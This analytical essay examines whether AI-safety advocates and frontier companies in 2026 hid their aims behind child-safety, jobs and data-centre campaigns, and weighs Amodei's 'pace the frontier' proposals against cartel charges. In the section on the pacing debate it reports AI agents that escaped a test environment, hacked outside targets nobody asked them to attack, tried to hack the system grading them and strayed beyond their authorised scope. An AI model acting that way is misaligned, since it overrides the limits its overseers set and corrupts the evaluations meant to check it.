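Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so critics could compare its old and new policies. They have a harder time detecting when a campaigner leaves out her main reason. By 2026, the AI disputes that drew crowds in the United States were about chatbots and teenagers, lost jobs and unwanted data centres. Some people whose greatest fear was extinction had joined these campaigns, and their critics suspect them of using other people's worries to win rules they want for a different purpose.

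### The critics and their targets

Marc Andreessen has dismissed public campaigning about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, makes a more specific accusation, reporting that organisers in Republican counties left climate change out of their case against data centres to avoid alarming conservatives, and concluding that the campaign is "recruiting our own people by hiding its colors".

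The writer concedes that this part of the argument relies more on motive than on proof. It also concerns different people. Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, organised the December 2025 letter in which about 230 groups asked for a national pause on data centres. The organisers supposedly hid a concern about the climate from conservatives, rather than a fear of extinction.

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) divides AI's opponents into factions, such as Hollywood unions protecting jobs and moralists who dislike machine-made entertainment. He writes that people who fear extinction disagree about whether to form "alliances of convenience" with the others. He also thinks groups with smaller worries took over the name "AI safety" to gain the authority of the scientists behind the extinction warning. If he is right, some apparent changes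 of subject come from different groups using the same name.

The critics tend to group together practices that should be judged differently. An advocate may open with chatbots and children because parents will listen, while also mentioning extinction in her speeches and on her website. She may join a coalition in which every group signs under its own name and can see what the others want. Or she may conceal an aim, by denying it when asked or by hiding who runs the campaign. Only concealment fits the bait-and-switch charge, and a parent can often check for it by asking the campaigner what else she wants and why.

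### A "gateway" to existential risk

Transformer published its article in spring 2026, after a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew a few dozen to a couple of hundred people. The protesters carried signs about computer chips and pausing AI, but an AI-generated illustration of the event showed a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. The article argued that the jobs banner would have been better politics. It called everyday worries about jobs and other present harms a possible "gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table".

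Polling explains the temptation to campaign on these issues. The same article cites a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation in which existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. In a trial that the Social Change Lab published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how much each harm made people willing to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

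John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, gave the quotation that critics could most easily use. "My primary concern is x-risk," he told Transformer, adding that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants safety advocates to run "full speed ahead" towards people who worry about their children or about data centres. Parents might reasonably dislike hearing their worries described as a side road, but Sherman has been open about his strategy. He described it to a journalist, his organisation has AI risk in its name, and his pitch to the public includes the claim that experts think AI "can kill everybody".

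Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of a few unaccountable billionaires holding too much power. If he believes that, campaigning on these issues is not a bait-and-switch, because they are part of his reason for campaigning. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that AI companies are the common source of the different harms people fear.

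A reader of Transformer pointed out a weakness in this reasoning in a comment on the article, which had described loss of control as a natural extension of concentrated power and job displacement. The reader objected that losing control means an AI acting against its overseers, which could happen in a world with full employment. Persuading a worker to fear unemployment therefore gives him no evidence that AI will escape human control. Using such concerns as a gateway is honest only if the campaigner then makes a separate argument about loss of control.

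Some of the strongest opposition to the strategy came from people who share its goal. In September 2025, Anton Leicht wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". He told Transformer that a popular movement would probably end up dropping existential risk, and that popular causes, such as a ban on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could lose both. Leicht had already warned that "transparent political opportunism" could hurt AI policy with both parties. His fear is nearly the opposite of the critics', since he expects the popular causes to win over voters but never lead to legislation on existential risk.

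In a survey of 17 experts two years earlier, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said that an external observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when they lead to the same outcomes as seeking power. It is harder still when a movement has a reason to join every popular cause.

### The argument over candour

The harshest accusation of dishonesty came from inside the movement. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that too many people in AI safety privately wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly argued for something milder to seem reasonable. They said that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention, and called it "lying for personal gain" because the people doing it gained influence.

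Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, the type of voluntary commitment that Anthropic had adopted that September. They claimed that some safety advocates praised such policies loudly while keeping quiet about wanting a complete stop. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that most of the AI safety community did not want one. Leahy and Alfour named few of these advocates and relied mostly on private conversations as evidence. They also had an interest in the outcome, since they were campaigning for a complete stop.

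One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, unless she misrepresents her preference elsewhere. The commenter accepted that hiding a belief could be misleading but denied that most people would call it a lie. The two sides were therefore closer than the word "lying" suggested, because both condemned false statements about what one wants, though they disagreed about staying silent.

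Other replies were similar. One person commenting on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on the Alignment Forum said he would press a button that stopped such research for 50 years, but saw little need to get everyone to say so. Another, quoted in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, had once made a similar complaint but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

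Alfour was disappointed by the claim that omission isn't lying. In *On Lies and Liars*, he writes that one critic defended it by citing the courtroom oath, in which witnesses promise "the whole truth" separately from the truth. The critic's point is fair for ordinary conversation, but the oath exists because a court relies on the witness, and a legislature relies on an expert in much the same way. An advocate who tells a committee what AI law it needs, but not that she thinks the law is far too weak to prevent the disaster she fears, has withheld something the committee would want to know.

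Leahy and Alfour mainly complained about people who understated their demands. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about children understates her reasons, which is a separate fault. She could commit either fault without the other, for instance by demanding a total halt but giving electricity bills as the reason.

In 2025, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the practical case for candour in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

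Soares thinks timidity also creates the suspicion that advocates complain about, and wrote that "people can often tell when you're being fishy." He had advised the people drafting California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. They kept the bill modest, and he noticed politicians such as J.D. Vance describing AI regulation as a way to protect large companies from new ones. He thinks listeners look for another motive because someone who truly expected everybody to die would not ask for annual reports.

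Soares undersold SB 1047, which also required developers to be able to shut their models down. And Andreessen made the capture charge in 2023 against people who were warning bluntly of extinction, so candour doesn't prevent it. Soares's other evidence was the praise for his forthcoming book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and he was asking readers to pre-order the book. He reported that most elected officials had declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised it in private would yet do so in public. A friend who helped to write SB 1047 told him that courage working in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023.

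Soares and Sherman may disagree less than it seems, because Soares's examples are officials and experts who have time to hear an argument, while the polls describe voters who have not heard it. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that policy groups worry too much about respectability. His campaign group, ControlAI, has put the danger of superintelligence directly to British politicians, and more than a hundred have supported the group. Officials will listen to the real reason at least some of the time, which weakens the excuse for hiding it from them.

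### Sanders and the data centres

The charge seems to fit Senator Bernie Sanders better than any other politician. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building data centres. Transformer reported that he had met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in Berkeley a month earlier. A critic could suspect that he came to fear extinction at that meeting but talked to voters about electricity instead.

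The dates don't support this. Before he went to Berkeley, Sanders warned in a December 2025 *Guardian* article that superintelligent AI might escape human control and threaten the human race, and he listed this beside the effects on jobs, democracy and the environment. Even the hostile chronology by Amuse on X dates his endorsement of a moratorium to within weeks of the environmental groups' letter that December, so he probably got the idea from those groups and not from MIRI.

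Politicians also took up the subject for their own reasons. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes potential allies for Sanders as far to the right as Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said in February that lost jobs were "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, and he worked with the Democrat Mark Warner on a bill to count them. Hawley's interest in jobs can be explained without assuming a secret interest in superintelligence.

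The data-centre protests would be an odd way to pursue such an interest. Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI, argues that they do little or nothing for safety. When pollsters asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words, very few gave one related to AI safety. Companies refused by one county usually find another. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year state ban on new data centres would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked ones elsewhere. The most advanced models are trained at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knew of no protest that had stopped one.

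Masley also fears that a moratorium could crowd out better laws, because voters may decide that a candidate who blocks data centres has dealt with AI. His argument applies less to Sanders, since he makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strong export controls. A national moratorium could slow AI, which someone afraid of extinction might want, and Sanders has said he has that fear.

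Masley's stronger point is about evidence. He describes an influential headline that led readers to think a data centre's ordinary water use had dried up local taps, when the story was about its construction. An advocate who repeated such a claim to recruit allies would be deceiving them even if she stated all her aims. Masley refuses to do this and says that, to his knowledge, others in AI safety don't either, though he can speak only for those he knows.

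### Children and the Great American AI Act

The charge is most serious when it concerns children, because parents' groups may lose laws they care about. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that Landau-Taylor lists among the lobbyists who fear extinction, is a good test of the charge. In April 2026 its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, criticised the Trump administration's plan for a national AI law. Carson (2026) objected in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* that states could keep only "generally applicable" laws protecting children, and that this would in effect stop them from regulating how companies develop models before release.

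A suspicious reader will notice that last objection, because someone afraid of a rogue AI would also want control over models before release. But that control matters for children too, because developers decide during training how a chatbot will respond to a lonely teenager. Carson did not have to invent either reason for wanting it.

That same month, Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) listed the supporters of the Tennessee senator's draft bill. ARI and the safety groups Encode AI and the AI Policy Network appeared beside ParentsSOS, Concerned Women for America and several songwriters' and publishers' associations. In the announcement, the AI Policy Network's director, Daniel Colson, spoke of superintelligence and of collecting data on "loss-of-control scenarios". ARI's allies could therefore see this other reason for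 supporting the bill alongside the conservative groups' concern for children.

The Great American AI Act then tested how far such alliances would hold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and required frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted that the draft did not force a company to obey its auditor, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

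In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate their "deployment". The line between the two is hard to draw. For example, if a state required companies to test a chatbot for sexual conversations with minors before releasing it, the state might call this a rule about a product for children, while a company could call it a rule about development. Transformer warned that the clause might override some child-safety laws without an adequate federal replacement.

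So the draft offered people who feared catastrophe much of what they wanted, partly at the expense of people who had joined the campaign to protect children. Transformer reported that safety advocates were divided, but Leicht was the only one it named as accepting the trade. He argued that the law would start building the federal capacity to govern AI, and that the country might not have time to wait for a better bill from a Democratic Congress. His argument is reasonable if powerful AI is close, but it is a poor one for a parent whose state has just passed a law about chatbots.

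Leicht can't be accused of betraying parents, because he had spent the previous year advising safety advocates not to campaign on parents' issues. The bait-and-switch charge would require a group to have recruited parents by talking about children and then given up laws protecting children in exchange for audits. No named group is on record as doing that. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group instead objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

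The allies were angrier. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the bill, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, organised a letter against it from more than 130 organisations. Its adviser Colin McGlynn said that AI had "flirted with children" and "pushed minors towards suicide", and that the bill would stop the only laws protecting them, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. He blamed Obernolte, Trahan and the technology companies, and did not accuse safety advocates of betraying children.

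Two signatories of that letter, Common Cause and Public Citizen, were still willing to work with safety groups in the autumn. On 16 September they signed a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The other signatories included the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The signatories wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding federal standards and independent audits, and for states to keep the power to go further.

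The letter is good evidence of an open coalition but weaker evidence that ARI would put children first. Safety groups had their own reason to protect state powers, because New York and California had passed laws on frontier AI. The signatories also listed extra rules on children's chatbots among the "other important measures" outside their minimum demands. The children's groups accepted that order of priorities when they signed, so nobody tricked them.

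Opponents of state regulation used children's safety in a similar way. In June the White House and Senate Republicans were discussing a deal to combine an override of some state AI laws with bills on children's online safety. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* observed that the children's bills could give the override a "political vehicle" it had lacked. The override's supporters were also open about this, and legislators have long packaged unpopular measures with popular ones. Any charge of bad faith based on such a pairing would therefore apply to both sides.

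### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The best-documented case of concealment in this debate involves OpenAI. In 2025 the company's lobbyists helped fight a California bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to identify young users and would ban advertising aimed at children.

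OpenAI's part in the measure was public from that day, so critics could attack it openly. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child-safety organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They said its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

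OpenAI was less open about a related group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which wrote to child-safety nonprofits around the country asking them to endorse a set of policies. Organisers told the San Francisco Standard that the coalition's approach gave no sign that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed it. Futurism, relaying the report, called the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reported that the coalition's public material also did not mention that OpenAI was its main funder. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, summarising an NBC Bay Area report, described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the group had existed without it.

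At least two organisations withdrew when they learned who was behind it. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, found out beforehand and declined to join, saying he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it deals with children. These decisions show that the omission affected who was willing to take part.

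A small nonprofit in another state had no reason to follow a Californian ballot measure, so OpenAI would have at best a partial defence in saying that anyone who followed the January announcement would have connected it with a coalition of nearly the same name. The people writing to the nonprofit could also have put the company's name in the email. The coalition stated its policies but concealed its sponsor, a company that those policies would regulate. A legislator reading the list of endorsements would have taken them for independent support.

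The concealment fits Andreessen's picture of a business hiding behind a moral cause better than anything he cited in 2023. It also fits the theory that OpenAI wanted weak rules, because the proposals, as Futurism noted, closely resembled earlier ones that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Golin took that view in April, when OpenAI published a child safety plan. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he called the plan's commitments "half-measures" meant to quiet public anger.

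On 28 August OpenAI (2026) later wrote to Newsom under its own name to support SB 1119, a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. If the coalition's emails in March had named OpenAI, Golin would still have refused, but the two groups that withdrew could have considered the company's involvement before lending their support.

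## The 2026 calls to "pace the frontier"

In the summer and autumn of 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies began asking for slower progress, not only for tests and disclosure. This made the accusation of regulatory capture more serious, because competitors who agree to hold back their products are acting as a cartel does, whatever their reasons.

### The letter, the resignation and the essay

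In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) noted in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

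The signatories wanted a way to slow frontier AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to ANI's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*, he feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they could not control. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, left open whether the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign. He cited no evidence that it was, and accusing Anthropic of recklessness would have been a strange way to build early support for its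 chief executive.

Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was the well-documented attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this forecast is his own guess.

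He proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and he wanted those countries' governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan. Critics who describe the leading companies as united behind one plan therefore overstate how much of it the others accepted.

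Amodei acknowledged that he had changed his mind. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He cited new evidence for the change, but Anthropic had already proposed much of the regulation he wanted. In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, it had asked for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The attack gave Amodei a more receptive audience for these proposals, but this was opportunism only in a mild sense, since the June documents were already public.

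### Vance, Sacks and the cartel argument

On 14 September Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it felt like a Trojan horse. IANS reported that he named no company and did not explain what he thought they hoped to gain. Stigler showed that industries ask for regulation quite often, so the requests were less strange than Vance suggested, but Stigler's work also gives good reason to be suspicious of them.

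Vance made a sharper argument on the All-In Podcast, which ANI reported two days later. He said that people who think they are building Frankenstein should stop building it instead of asking for a world government to control it. But he also qualified his Trojan horse remark, saying that everyone he knew had told him Amodei was "very earnest" and wasn't seeking regulatory capture. He complained instead that Anthropic was denying access to companies desperate for tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of its newest models.

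David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, made the most practical objection. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall (2026) reproduces at length, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and claimed to be extending their lead, so they could slow down at once if their unreleased models frightened them. He argued that they did not need an antitrust exemption, a new approval process, or evaluators to police competitors who had not reached the frontier. He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named.

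Sacks also suggested a selfish motive for slowing down. Companies whose products enable a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, and customers don't want models that behave unpredictably, so he argued that after Hugging Face it was good business to give up some power for reliability. He concluded that the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down, but if they demanded their preferred regulation in return, the public would know that they were seeking regulatory capture. This was a better argument than his 2025 accusation because the companies' later conduct could support or undermine it.

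*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the cartel argument most fully. It argues that AI companies lose money because each must keep spending on larger models to avoid falling behind, so a joint slowdown would let them all save money without fear of being overtaken. The article compares the plan with one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression for trade associations that would keep prices high. It also recalls that American railway cartels lobbied for published rates, which stopped their members from secretly undercutting one another. It argues that embedded evaluators would let AI companies watch each other in the same way.

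The railway comparison is the strongest part. Cartels often collapse because their members cheat, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace development. But an evaluator who only checks safety practices doesn't help a cartel. The comparison works if the companies have also agreed to limit what they build, and they can't lawfully carry out that part of Amodei's plan without the government.

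The argument about money fits OpenAI, whose losses were still growing, better than it fits Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic had turned a profit two quarters in a row and was winning the race. His own objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. He agreed that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he did not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the leading company's direction.

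### What one company can do alone

The answer to Sacks from Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter was that a company that slows down alone is likely to lose its place to one that doesn't. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his later essay that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead and a second would erase it. If the company behind is less careful, the world may end up no safer.

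Even if there are only two leaders, as Sacks claims, each still has to worry about the other. He told them that the easiest solution was to "agree not to build" superintelligence. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, and that courts condemn a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output without weighing the reasons for it. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but set their timetables separately. Holland & Knight sells legal advice to companies in this position, so it has some interest in emphasizing the danger, but competition officials drew a similar distinction.

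Those officials were nevertheless sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, invited the companies to discuss their concerns.

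OpenAI agreed with the officials about its own discussions. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown, so Lehane's statement doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that some forms of coordination would need government support.

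| Step | Can one company take it alone? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delay its own training or releases | Yes | Nothing |
| Admit outside evaluators | Yes | Nothing |
| Share information about threats with competitors | No | Probably no new law, though a Senate proposal would remove some doubt |
| Agree with competitors to limit training or delay releases | No | An antitrust waiver or government mediation |
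| Slow a competitor that refuses | No | Legislation |
| Slow Chinese developers | No | An agreement between governments that each can check |

The Senate proposal came from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. It would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. This is much narrower than protecting agreements to limit the pace of development, so it would be of little use to a cartel.

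Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. They had good reason to worry about a waiver for joint limits, because competitors would then decide how much each of them could build. If Congress set the limits itself, the companies would not need to agree on anything or get a waiver. Amodei said that regulation covering every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to pace progress, and the five principles he proposed in November do not include a waiver.

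An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC had also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry was about AI safety.

China is the hardest case, because if nobody can check both it and the United States, a slowdown in one helps the other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but Beijing has not offered to admit any evaluators. Sacks also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

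Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without permission, as Sacks said, and Amodei had not denied it. But Sacks was wrong to suggest that separate decisions by the two companies could replace a rule for everyone, at least for a slowdown that lasted longer than their lead.

### Releases, delays and a flotation

Reuters reported that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. In November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), the company released two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and went public on the Nasdaq. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Before going public, Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

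None of this strictly contradicts the September essay, because Amodei wrote there that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". That definition is so loose that almost any release schedule would satisfy it. To judge whether he meant what he said, a reader has to look for something the company gave up.

OpenAI held back its own models first. By 25 September it had paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. Both steps followed misbehaviour by OpenAI's own systems, so they are better evidence that the company was dealing with its failures than that it was pacing itself on principle. They still show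 that a frontier developer can pause without a new law.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's main sacrifice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also set out his five principles for legislation. The company had voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Small-scale research continued. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than a hundred others, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

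Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and said that no incident had prompted the delay to training, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This lends some support to Amodei's worry about being overtaken and suggests that Sacks was too quick to call the frontier a duopoly.

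A cynic could point out that Anthropic announced the hold on releases after it had launched two models and sold its shares. The training delay is also difficult for outsiders to check, because large projects slip for many reasons and the public never saw the original schedule. Evaluators with real access to the company could check it. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that they had the same access as employees, since companies are reluctant to expose trade secrets.

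The market's reaction doesn't reveal the motive either. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day the essay appeared, so the delay does not seem to have alarmed investors, although other news may have moved the price. The essay also advertised Claude's abilities. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day after readers noticed Amodei's remark that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

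Anthropic partly met the standard Sacks set in September. It delayed a model without waiting for Congress or asking for anything in exchange, which counters his charge that the companies were holding out for their preferred regulation. In February it had dropped its promise to pause alone, so the delay went slightly beyond its commitments. But six weeks is a short delay for a company that says the danger may be catastrophic, and the real test is whether it would wait longer if the safety work took longer.

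### Would the proposals protect incumbents?

The effect of Amodei's principles on competition depends first on who would have to follow them. He wants them to apply to companies at or near the frontier. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed covering developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

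Critics have a fair point about the spending test, because it could cover a new company with billions in investment and no sales yet, which SB 53 largely spares. A cartel would want to cover that company, but so would someone worried about safety, because a model is no less dangerous when its maker has no revenue. The test would still spare ordinary start-ups, since few companies spend $1 billion a year on research. If the duties cost $20 million a year, a company just above the threshold would pay the equivalent of 2 per cent of its research budget, which would be a burden but is unlikely to put it out of business.

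| Proposal | Likely effect on smaller competitors | Likely effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training, internal use and release | Small above the threshold, none below it | Some, since a developer must consider what others may do with the model |
| Tests by the government or licensed testers, with power to block | Large if decisions are slow or testers are scarce | Large if officials distrust releases that nobody can recall |
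| Embedded evaluators | Small | Small |
| A 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps improve the next | Mixed, with the greatest cost to the leader | Small |
| Safety and security standards that rise with capability | Moderate | Potentially severe |

The power to block a model is the closest of these to entry control in Stigler's sense, and to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023. It would cover training and internal use as well as release. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have this power. Amodei did ask for a defined administrative process. A fixed deadline, after which a model could go ahead unless officials had given reasons for stopping it, would protect newcomers better. Congress would also have to ensure there were enough licensed testers, because otherwise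 companies that already work with them could get their models tested first. thezvi worried instead that companies would learn to satisfy the tests without becoming any safer.

The waiting period looks much less like protection for the leader. During the wait, a developer that had finished a model greatly improving on earlier ones could use it for safety and security work but not to make its successor more capable. A regulator could extend the period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and wants the law to impose a wait four to six times as long on everyone.

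The company with the best model would lose the most from this rule, because it would have to set aside the best research tool. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its own systems, so this would be a real loss. Competitors with weaker models might catch up in the meantime, especially if Congress applied the rule only to models that advance the frontier. On the other hand, a new company with few researchers may depend more on AI for research, while a large one could put its staff to work during the wait. On balance, a leader trying to preserve its position would have chosen a different rule.

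Amodei also rejected two protections that companies often want. He argued that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Sacks had accused the companies in September of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, but Amodei's November proposal would keep companies liable.

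His proposal would also leave state laws in place, although in 2025 he had accepted that a federal disclosure rule could override them. He said he changed his position because the situation was urgent. The change makes his proposal less convenient for Anthropic, which would have to follow stricter state rules as well as the federal one. OpenAI said it supported Obernolte and Trahan's framework, whose June draft would have overridden state laws on developing models. The two companies therefore disagreed on one of the terms that mattered most to both, which is some evidence against the charge that they were building a cartel.

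### Open models

The critics' strongest argument concerns open models. Amodei's last principle would let officials stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the corresponding safety and security standards. For Anthropic, security includes preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Unless the law made an exception, a standard requiring this could rule out publishing the weights of models above that level, while companies that sell access to closed models could comply by securing their computers.

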